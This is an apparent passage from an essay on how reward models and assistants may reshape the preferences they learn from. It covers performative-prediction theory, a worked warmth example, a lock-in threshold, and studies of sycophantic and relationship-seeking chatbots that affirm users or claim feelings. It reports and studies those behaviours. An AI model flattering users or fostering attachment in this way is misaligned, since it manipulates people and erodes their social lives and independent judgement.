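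Sotiropoulos and Rutterford draw a different conclusion from Leonard Higgins's pamphlet on the London market at the end of the nineteenth century, which described how dealers priced options using average past fluctuations and rules of thumb. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford argue that such practical knowledge also performs markets, so the thesis shouldn't depend on any single model. This protects the thesis from the historical evidence but makes it nearly impossible to refute. Every market contains some practical knowledge, so the claim again becomes trivial in the way Healy describes.

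### Four tests

To show that a model made itself true, a researcher would need to establish four things.

1. **Exposure.** The people measured really encountered the model, or something that carried its influence.
2. **Timing.** The fit improved after people began using the model and was not already improving before.
3. **Rival explanations.** Nothing else that changed can account for the improvement.
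4. **Substitution.** A different model would have produced a different outcome.

There is good evidence that traders were exposed to the formula in the later 1970s, when they carried the sheets and clearing firms monitored their deltas. The evidence is much weaker for April 1973, when the exchange opened and Mixon finds the steep fall in prices. Gladstein's firm had the formula's prices on opening day, but probably few others did.

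The level of prices changed when it should have, at least for McDonald's. The timing of the flat line is harder to judge because neither set of data covers a period before traders used the formula, so we can't measure any improvement. Rubinstein's data on individual companies begin in 1976, three years after traders started using the formula, and index options, which fit best of all, did not exist until 1983.

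The level of prices is weak evidence that the model made itself true, since a new exchange would probably have lowered prices anyway. The flat line is stronger evidence. Greater efficiency can't easily explain why implied volatility was nearly flat in 1986 but sloped steeply a few years later, when there is no sign that trading had become harder. Spreading would explain the flatness, but it could also be that traders gave little thought to crashes until they lived through one, and nobody has ruled this out.

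The finance case does worst on substitution, because no comparable market used a rival formula. MacKenzie's doubled price sets an outer limit on which formulas could have succeeded, but it doesn't show how many fall within that limit. The line has sloped ever since the crash, which is one hint that the flat line was not inevitable. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that traders' use of the formula flattened implied volatility, but doesn't prove it.

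### From traders to users

Some of the mechanisms that could have made the formula true have no equivalent for a reward model. Ferraro and colleagues say that people must know about a theory before they can fulfil it. An assistant's users know nothing about its reward model, so on a strict reading they couldn't make it true. But the options market suggests that only some people need to know. Traders who had never heard of the formula still had to match the prices of competitors who used it. With an assistant, the developer acts on the reward model and users react to the result.

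This makes exposure wider but harder to trace. MacKenzie could ask traders whether they had used Black's sheets. Users can report which assistant they use and how often, but they can't tell which of its behaviors come from the reward model and which come from its training text or the developer's instructions.

The reward model would also have to change what people like. Healy points out that the formula changed how option traders tried to make money, but not their motive. Research on whether studying economics makes students more selfish is a closer parallel. Some experiments suggest that it does, but Ferraro and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which business students gave less to needy students from the start of their course, so they may already have been less generous. Researchers could similarly conclude that an assistant changed its regular users' preferences, when those users may have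 chosen it because they already liked the way it writes.

Reward models also have no equivalent of arbitrage, which pulled option prices towards the formula. Someone who prefers the response that the reward model scores lower loses nothing, and nobody profits by correcting them, so there is no general reason to expect people's preferences to converge on the model. Any influence would have to come from something like habit or changed expectations, and it could be weak or even move preferences away from the model.

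But arbitrage also caused people who used bad formulas to lose money, and reward models lack that safeguard too. Healy notes that markets differ from politics or cultural taste because participants can measure success in money. If a reward model overrates long answers, nobody goes bankrupt, and the assistant can keep producing them as long as people tolerate them. The "crude claim" that MacKenzie rejects for options is therefore harder to dismiss for matters of taste. Two quite different reward models might each end up with users whose preferences match its scores. This wouldn't apply to everything an assistant does, since code that doesn't run will annoy people whatever they are used to. But nothing like the 1987 crash would reveal that people's taste in prose had drifted.

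The four tests also apply to preference models, and the most useful lesson from finance may be to look at a model's mistakes. If people come to prefer accurate answers, their own experience could explain the change. The evidence would be stronger if users of one assistant came to share an odd preference present in its reward model from the start, while users of a competing assistant did not. Substitution was the hardest test to apply in finance because options traders had largely settled on one formula, which left MacKenzie with nothing to compare it with. It may be easier to apply here because several companies now train assistants on different reward models.

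Timing, however, is harder to establish for reward models, because developers keep retraining them. The option formula stayed the same after 1973. Traders revised their estimates of volatility, but Rubinstein's test doesn't depend on those estimates, so any improvement in the formula's fit on that test had to come from a change in prices. If a new reward model agrees with people better than its predecessor did, it may have learned more about preferences that never changed. A comparable test requires keeping an old reward model unchanged and comparing it with later human judgements. Retraining also means that people who shift towards one reward model will face a successor that has shifted towards them, whereas option prices had a fixed formula to move towards.

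## The mathematics of retraining on data the model has influenced

Since 2020, researchers in a branch of machine-learning theory called performative prediction have studied mathematically whether people and successive reward models ever stop shifting towards each other, and where they end up.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), started the field. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote it, later wrote the work of the same name that distinguishes learning from steering.

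Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying it. For a reward model, the map would give the distribution of judgements people would make after using an assistant trained with that model. Nobody knows this function for a real product, but it allows precise definitions.

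A model's performative risk is its average penalty on the data its deployment produces. This is harder to minimise than an ordinary average penalty because any change to the model alters both its predictions and the data used to test them.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, since it raises the true chance only to 77%, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. The error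 is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which more than offsets the error from exaggerating.

A developer can test a model for stability by deploying it, retraining once on the resulting data and checking whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is much harder to confirm, because it requires comparing every possible model on the data that each would produce. Ordinary retraining is a search only for a stable model, so finding the optimal one generally requires a method that accounts for the model's influence on the data.

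### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness

Sensitivity is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If raising a model's score by 1 raises everyone's taste by 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.4.

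Strong convexity describes how sharply the penalty rises as a model departs from the best fit. When the penalty is nearly flat, many models fit about equally well, and a small change in the data can move the best fit far. The smoothness constant, which should be low despite its name, limits how much the slope of the penalty can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. The data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity times the distance between the models. Multiplying by the smoothness gives the largest possible difference in the slope of the training loss, and dividing by the strong convexity gives the largest possible distance between the two retrained models. If the sensitivity times the smoothness, divided by the strong convexity, is below 1, the models end the round closer together than they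 began. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the same model from any starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is missing. Suppose an outcome is always 0 when the model predicts a half or more, and always 1 when it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because people's reaction jumps instead of changing gradually. If the penalty is linear, and so not strongly convex, the model can swing between extremes however weak its influence.

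This matters for reward models because their usual logarithmic penalty flattens out at extreme scores and so isn't strongly convex. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extend the theory to such penalties by showing that algorithms can reach stability if they keep their regret low. Regret is an algorithm's excess penalty compared with the best single model in hindsight. Reward models are also neural networks, in which very different parameters can produce the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines the distribution map on a model's predictions, which suits reward models better because people can react only to a model's behaviour. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis also doesn't cover strong influence, where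 the combined factor is far above 1.

### A worked example

Suppose people choose between a warm response and a plain one. Their taste for warmth, t, is the difference between the two responses' scores that would correctly predict their choices. It starts at t₀ = 1, so 73% prefer the warm response. In each generation, the reward model learns the current taste exactly, and the policy then shows people k times that much warmth.

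The number k depends on β, the weight on the divergence penalty in the training formula. If the reference model writes warm and plain responses equally often, k is 1/β, so a β of 0.5 gives a k of 2.

People's taste then moves from its original value by a fraction a of the gap between that value and what the policy shows:

next taste = t₀ + a × (k × t − t₀)

People come to like what they see when *a* is positive and tire of it when *a* is negative. Predictions in other fields can also make their outcomes more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts a forecast of a patient's death, which may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, with a forecast that a patient will return to hospital, which may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

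| a | k | Loop gain (a × k) | Taste in successive generations | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1, 1.2, 1.28, 1.31 | 1.33 |
| −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | 1, 0.8, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1, 2, 3.2, 4.64 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The loop gain is the factor by which a shift in one generation is multiplied in the next. With a gain of 0.4, the first shift of 0.2 leads to further shifts of 0.08, 0.032 and so on. The total is the first shift divided by 1 minus the gain, or about 0.33. Taste settles whenever the gain lies between −1 and 1. For a squared-error penalty, the absolute value of the gain equals the combined factor in Perdomo and colleagues' proof.

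When k is 6, each shift is larger than the one before and taste grows without limit. In practice, this means nearly everyone chooses the warm response, since 99% already do at a taste of 4.64. If people tire of warmth, the gain at the same k is −1.2, and taste swings back and forth more widely each time.

The total effect depends on the first shift as well as the gain, so a low gain can still produce a large effect and a positive gain can produce none. When k is 1, the policy shows people exactly as much warmth as they already want, so there is no first shift to multiply. In this example, the loop starts only if the policy exaggerates or understates people's taste, or the reward model misestimates it.

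### Why accuracy cannot reveal the loop

At a resting point, the next taste equals the current taste, which the reward model has learned exactly, so the model's error is zero. This holds at 1.33, where people have come to like warmth more, at 0.86, where they have come to like it less, and at 1, where their taste hasn't changed. A developer who checks only the error can't tell these cases apart.

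The error before the process settles is no more informative. With a = 0.2 and k = 2, people's preferences move away from each reward model once they have used the assistant trained with it. The resulting error is 0.2 for the first model, 0.08 for the second and 0.03 for the third, which looks to the developer like steady improvement.

The average logarithmic penalty differs between resting points because it also depends on how much people disagree. It is 0.58 at the original taste, 0.51 at a taste of 1.33 and 0.61 at 0.86. The lowest figure comes from the population whose taste has moved furthest towards agreement, but a developer would naturally assume it belonged to the best model.

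The same penalty makes the performative optimum an alarming target. Suppose a reward model scored warmth at 5. The policy would show 10, and taste would rise to 2.8. The model would then predict that 99% of people prefer warmth when only 94% do, but its average penalty would be 0.29, below the 0.51 at the stable point. Higher scores would lower the penalty further. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak, but their proof requires a strongly convex penalty, and this one is not strongly convex.

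*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that, with squared error, the stable and optimal models are the same if deployment shifts only the average of the data. They differ if deployment also changes how much people's tastes vary. If the gain is 0.4 and each extra point of score widens the spread of tastes by 0.3, the stable model's average error is 25% higher than the optimal model's. The optimal model understates the average taste, which keeps people's tastes more alike and easier to predict.

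Even a full record of people's tastes from the first deployment onwards may not reveal why they changed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies retraining that follows linear rules like the one in the example, and derives limits on what can be identified from the sequence of models. Such a limit can arise in the example, where tastes of 1.2, 1.28 and 1.31 could come from an original taste of 1 that the policy exaggerated. They could equally come from an original taste of 1.33 if the policy exaggerates nothing, a is 0.4, and the first reward model underestimated taste at 1. In that case the first assistant pushed taste down, and the later rise is a recovery. The two histories give identical numbers after deployment, so only a measurement taken before it could distinguish them.

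### If taste does not spring back

The formula so far contains a pull back towards t₀. If the assistant stopped showing extra warmth, taste would return to 1 in the next generation. People may not be so resilient. Suppose that taste instead moves from wherever it currently is:

next taste = t + a × (k × r − t)

Here r is the reward model's estimate of taste. Let k be 1, so that the policy doesn't exaggerate, and let a be 0.2 again. If the first reward model wrongly estimates a taste of 1 as 1.5, people's taste moves to 1.1. The next reward model correctly learns 1.1 and the policy shows 1.1, so taste stays there instead of returning to 1.

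Without the pull back toward 1, any taste is a resting point when k is 1, so small random errors accumulate. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1, taste takes a random step of about 0.02 per generation and has typically moved by 0.2 after 100 generations. With the pull, it would stay within a few hundredths of 1. Exaggeration also becomes more dangerous. With k at 2, taste goes 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and never settles, whereas with the pull it settled at 1.33.

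This version falls outside the original theory, which assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of what came before it. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term "stateful" for settings where the data also depends on that history.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a closely related process. In their equations, a model produces several candidates and a user picks one, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two candidates. The next model trains on the picks, and users' preferences then drift towards the average of what that model produces, with nothing to return them to where they started. If the model trains only on users' picks, a kind of output that begins far enough ahead, both in the model and in people's preferences, eventually crowds out everything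 else, so the starting point determines which kind remains.

Wei and colleagues find that mixing in enough data from a fixed reference set makes every starting point lead to the same outcome. Their bound for one step of retraining multiplies a change in the model by at least six, so it guarantees convergence only when users' picks make up less than a sixth of the training data. This is a worst case, and a real system might converge with a much larger share. The reference data must also stay fixed, which newly collected human judgements might not. Experiments with image generators and the small language model GPT-2 support the mathematics. However, the equations assume that preferences drift, and the experiments don't establish whether real people's preferences do, or how fast.

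Even with a pull back, limited data can keep retraining from settling. Kabra and Patel show that if each round uses the same number of samples, the model keeps fluctuating around the stable point. In their formula, the variance of these fluctuations is 19% higher than that of a single estimate when the gain is 0.4, and more than five times as high when the gain is 0.9. They propose using more samples in later rounds or holding each new model increasingly close to the last. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses the problem of limited data by examining how to put error bars on the models in a retraining sequence. This requires estimating how sensitive the data are to the model, which researchers usually don't know.

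### Outside influences and unusual raters

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which one part responds to the model and the rest changes independently of it. The independent part weakens the feedback loop. If it makes up 30% of the data, the combined factor in the convergence condition falls by 30%.

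Suppose that 30% of judgements come from people who never use the assistant and whose taste stays at 1, and that the reward model learns the average. With a at 0.2 and k at 6, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.84, and the system settles instead of growing without limit. But the reward model settles at 5.4 and users' taste at 7.25, so convergence is hardly reassuring. With k at 2, the reward model settles at 1.19 and users' taste at 1.28, while everyone else stays at 1. The reward model is then wrong about both groups, and the difference between the two groups' tastes reveals the assistant's influence, provided they would otherwise have been the same.

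If the outside part keeps changing, the stable point moves and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic showed this in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people, some of whose data responded to the lender's model. Retraining did better with a larger outside part if that part stayed fixed, but if it jumped at random each round, retraining did worse the more slowly the outside part's share faded.

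Retraining can also go wrong when the people who supply the data react differently from the people who use the product. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a route-planning app tested on drivers in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case for the developer, the test drivers behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite. Retraining on the test group then produces what they call an "empirical echo chamber", a model that looks better and better on its sample while getting worse for the population.

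The warmth example shows how large the gap might be. If k = 2 and the raters come to like warmth (a = 0.2) while the wider public tires of it (a = −0.2), retraining on the raters leads to a reward model at 1.33, with zero error on the raters' preferences. When the public uses the resulting assistant, the public's taste for warmth falls to 0.67. The model predicts that 79% of people prefer the warm response, but only 66% of the public do.

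Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how bad this could be, based on the share of people in the sample whose data changed after deployment, but they do not claim that it happens often. They illustrate the limits with records of 60,147 Germans who had lost their jobs, of whom 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded respect within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's average log loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. Of that 0.3, 0.29 allows for people's reactions and 0.01 for ordinary sampling error. The limit is loose, since guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, but it shows that a large sample gives little protection when even 3% of its members have reacted.

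Their results also suggest keeping the first model, which has the tightest guarantee because its training data came from before people began to react. Later samples are still useful for estimating how strongly people react.

### The trust threshold

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model mathematically how a whole population might become stuck. Their model covers beliefs, rather than tastes, about a question with a true answer. One assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, the assistant and the users each take a new measurement with some random error. Each user combines their own measurements with the assistant's latest estimate, and the assistant combines its own measurements with all the users' latest estimates.

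Every estimate comes with a level of confidence, and a trust weight sets how much of it the recipient accepts. A weight of 0.1 means treating someone's stated confidence as worth a tenth of what they claim. If λ₁ is the assistant's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the assistant, the population fails to reach the truth when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With N = 101, there are 100 users. If each gains one unit of confidence, the assistant adds up 100 × λ₁ units, and each user then takes back λ₂ times that amount. If both weights are 0.1, each user gets back exactly one unit. If both are 0.11, each gets back 1.21 units, a 21% rise in confidence without any new evidence. After 20 such round trips, confidence has multiplied 45 times. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing and the early errors stay. Below the threshold, the returned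 confidence shrinks with each round trip, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. The left-hand side acts as a loop gain, although it multiplies confidence instead of a shift in preferences.

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition because weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to meet it. They also simulate conversations and analyze chat logs, but the theorem depends entirely on its assumptions.

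Under the theorem, the final belief will miss the truth, but the theorem does not give the size of the error. As printed, it refers to the average of each person's own measurements, which would always approach the truth, whereas the proof concerns the combined belief. In the equations, the error can be tiny. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the typical final error is only about 3% of the typical error in a single measurement, because the group pools a great many measurements before its confidence grows out of control. The population is then permanently far too confident in a nearly correct answer. A large error would require much stronger trust, noisier measurements or a bias that everyone shares.

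The most important assumption is that both users and the assistant double-count evidence. Users treat the assistant's estimate as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier views, and the assistant is updated on users' views as if its earlier estimates had not influenced them. This is realistic for the assistant, since standard training treats preferences as fixed. Users may well double-count too, because they can't see which parts of an answer came from people like them.

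Correcting the error on the users' side would achieve little. If every user could subtract their own contribution from the assistant's estimate, the multiplier would fall only from 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ to 99 × λ₁ × λ₂, because the other 99 users' views also contain the assistant's earlier output. Correcting it on the assistant's side would end the loop, but the developer would have to learn only from what people had found out for themselves, which is very hard to do with real preference data.

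The threshold also seems to imply that lock-in becomes almost certain as an assistant gains users, provided that trust doesn't fall as the group grows. With a million users, weights of just over 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust does tend to fall. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

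A more specific reason to doubt the assumption for reward models is that training minimises an average penalty. Doubling the number of raters with the same mix of views therefore doesn't make the scores more extreme, and each rater's influence is inversely proportional to the number of raters. If λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the assistant's judgement more than their own, regardless of the number of users.

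Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies between people and over time, provided that it changes slowly and the total stays above the threshold. These conditions may not hold when people catch an assistant in a mistake and lose trust in it. The theorem also leaves out fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people, which the paper mentions as forces against lock-in.

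Because a taste for warmth has no true value, the nearest equivalent is the taste people would have had without the assistant. The private measurements then correspond to what people learn about their own preferences elsewhere, which plays the same role as the pull towards t₀ in the worked example. That pull stays equally strong from one generation to the next, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model, above the threshold, growing confidence eventually makes the effect of the private measurements negligible.

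## What using an assistant does to people's preferences

The worked example depended on *a*, the fraction by which people's taste moves towards what an assistant shows them. Its value of 0.2 was only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. But researchers have begun to test whether using an assistant changes what people want. Their experiments have lasted from a few minutes to a few months, and have looked at whom people choose to confide in, how much they enjoy warm and cold chatbots, which words they use and what they think about politics.

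Comparing people before and after they use an assistant proves little by itself, because people's goals change over months anyway as they get older and their circumstances change (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026). Random assignment deals with this problem because such changes affect every group alike. But most of the longer experiments assign people to different assistants or topics, and few include a group that uses no assistant. Without that group, comparing the others doesn't reveal any effect that all the assistants share. This may matter in practice, because in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, several changes over successive sessions were similar in direction and size in every group.

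### Whom people want to talk to

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

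Five minutes with an AI made people only slightly more likely to choose AI. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the group that talked to an AI had chosen AI, as had 62.2% of the group that talked to a person. Afterwards, the share was about 2 points higher in the first group and about 17 points lower in the second. The main effect seems to have been that people pleasantly surprised the participants, who rated their human listeners as less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also found the AI more supportive than expected, by 1.07 points, but this changed the overall balance of choices very little.

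These before-and-after figures are approximate, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". Assignment also wasn't perfectly random, because the software moved people to the AI group when it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes.

In the same experiments, ratings also depended on who gave them. People who had chosen an AI and got one enjoyed the conversation more than any other group and found it more empathetic. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI rated it about the same as others rated human listeners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. Yet an automated grader found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both cases. A developer who hears only from people who chose its assistant will therefore get higher ratings for the same responses, so composition change can also arise this way.

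Shi and colleagues analysed a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Some received personal topics, some received non-personal topics, and others could talk about anything. At the start and end of the trial, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a human.

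| Topic of daily conversations | Chose AI at start | Chose AI at end | Change in choosing AI (points) | Change in choosing a human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, so the trial can show that the topic matters. A month of chatting about impersonal subjects left people no more inclined to confide in an AI, which suggests that their preferences changed only for the kind of conversation they had tried. No group went without AI, so the trial can't show how a month of daily use compares with none.

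However, the groups began 11 points apart, more than chance would usually produce if each contained about a third of the 981 participants. The researchers had enrolled 2,539 people but excluded many for missing tasks or surveys, so those who remained may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high after personal conversations as after non-personal ones. A real effect is therefore likely, but its exact size is uncertain. The study also measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

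Within the trial, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. Causation could run either way, because people who already find a chatbot comforting will probably confide in it more and so receive more validation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied validation directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever users thought, a neutral one, and one that challenged them. Over three weeks, participants each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of these versions, while a fourth group had none. The four groups totaled 1,364 people.

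People generally preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 of a point weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, although they spent as much time with other people. The weekly question asked participants about their assigned chatbot, so the group without AI can't serve as a comparison for the main result, which shows the effect of sycophancy but not the effect of using an AI.

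Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep. They did so because sycophancy would make the most difference there, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Liking it less, wanting it more

People can want to return to something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with relationship-seeking models, which joke, claim to have feelings and act as though they care about the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by adding or subtracting up to one full dose of the vector. The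 versions ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half discussed government policy. After every conversation, they rated how engaging the model was on a 100-point scale.

In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, their lead was down to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the convergence came from people growing to like the cold versions more. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout, so the change was in how pleasant they found the models.

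Attachment, meanwhile, increased. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. It averaged 6 points higher with warm versions than with cold ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future nearly 6 points higher, after adjusting for their initial answers.

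This seems to have required repeated sessions. In a second trial, 1,506 people each had a single session with one of the same five versions, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on their intentions a month later.

Liking and wanting moved in opposite directions on average, but only 23% of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less. In 45% both increased, in 18% both declined, and the remaining 14% came to like it more without becoming attached. Warmth made the unhealthy combination more common, adding about one case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. But much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly have been a reaction to the study ending. When Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, 44% did so, with no overall difference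 between warm and cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in AI training overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The ratings support this for engagingness, but they leave the sign of *a* unclear. People enjoyed the warm versions less over time, which looks like fatigue and would make *a* negative, but they enjoyed the cold versions more, which looks like adaptation to what they were shown and would make *a* positive.

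The ratings also don't measure whether someone who has spent a month with a warm model would choose a warm response over a cold one. That person might find the warm model duller than before and still find a cold reply even duller.

### Is there too much of a good thing?

The same team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with 0.28 of a dose of the steering vector. In the trial, half a dose was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so the industry appears to be approaching the level with the strongest effect on users.

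A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without one. If people have always liked moderate warmth, training on their judgements will bring each generation of models closer to it, even if nobody's taste changes. Developers may also have decided to make their products friendlier.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models and found no such trend for sycophancy. This is a little surprising, because Kirk and colleagues found that steering Llama towards relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic. But the two teams used very different prompts. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the models decision problems from economics, such as how to allocate a portfolio, which give a chatbot less occasion to act like a friend. A model could also become chattier and more personal over the years without agreeing with users more often.

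Their main experiment suggests that people want only so much agreement. The 1,500 participants made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

That seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who let 500 people try all three of their versions and found that 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But the two experiments had different baselines. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the validating language from their neutral version, so people were choosing between some agreement and almost none. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it, and their sycophantic version added to that. Both results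 make sense if people like moderate agreement and dislike an excess. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern for warmth, with full-strength warmth less popular than half-strength.

In the worked example, taste could grow without limit when *k*, the amount by which the policy exaggerates, was high enough. These results make such growth less likely for warmth and flattery, since an assistant that exaggerated too much would start to lose ratings. A milder loop, in which taste shifts and then settles, remains possible. The preferred amount might itself change as people use an assistant. Kirk and colleagues report that too much warmth backfires especially over longer periods, which would limit the loop, but their trial lasted only four weeks.

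### Picking up a chatbot's words

Evidence of longer-term influence comes from the way people speak. ChatGPT's early models used certain words, such as "delve", far more than human writers do. In a version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They kept only episodes that sounded unscripted, since ChatGPT might have written part of a script.

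Vocabulary changes all the time, so Yakura and colleagues compared each word with a combination of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this comparison 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was individually convincing for only 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates, the average trend for these words was flat.

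Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last six months of the data it was 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all categories. OpenAI's later models use the word much less, which could explain why people returned to their old habits, but less easily why they ended up saying it less than before. More likely, people began to avoid "delve" because it had become famous as a sign of AI writing, which would be a small case of counterperformativity. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use has stayed high.

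The direction of an assistant's influence may therefore depend on whether people notice it. In a controlled experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no AI present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the AI's vocabulary.

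Participants also chose between the two words as labels for a picture, and picked the AI's word 63% of the time. Of the findings on this link, this is the closest to the data a reward model learns from, because it is a choice between two options. If people would otherwise have been evenly split, 63% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.53 under the Bradley–Terry formula. That difference, after only a short game, is more than twice the first shift of 0.2 in the worked example.

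But hardly anyone cares whether a picture shows a mug or a cup, and the researchers measured the effect within minutes. People may be much less flexible about whether an answer should be brief or whether it should admit doubt.

The podcast study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It covers years of ordinary speech, but people may say a word more often without preferring responses that contain it. The study also can't show that a reward model caused ChatGPT to overuse certain words.

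The spread of these words affects retraining, wherever they came from. Researchers had hoped that original human language would keep successive models from drifting, much as the fixed reference data does in Wei and colleagues' equations. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent reference, because assistants now influence how people write and speak even when they aren't using one.

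### Opinions and decisions

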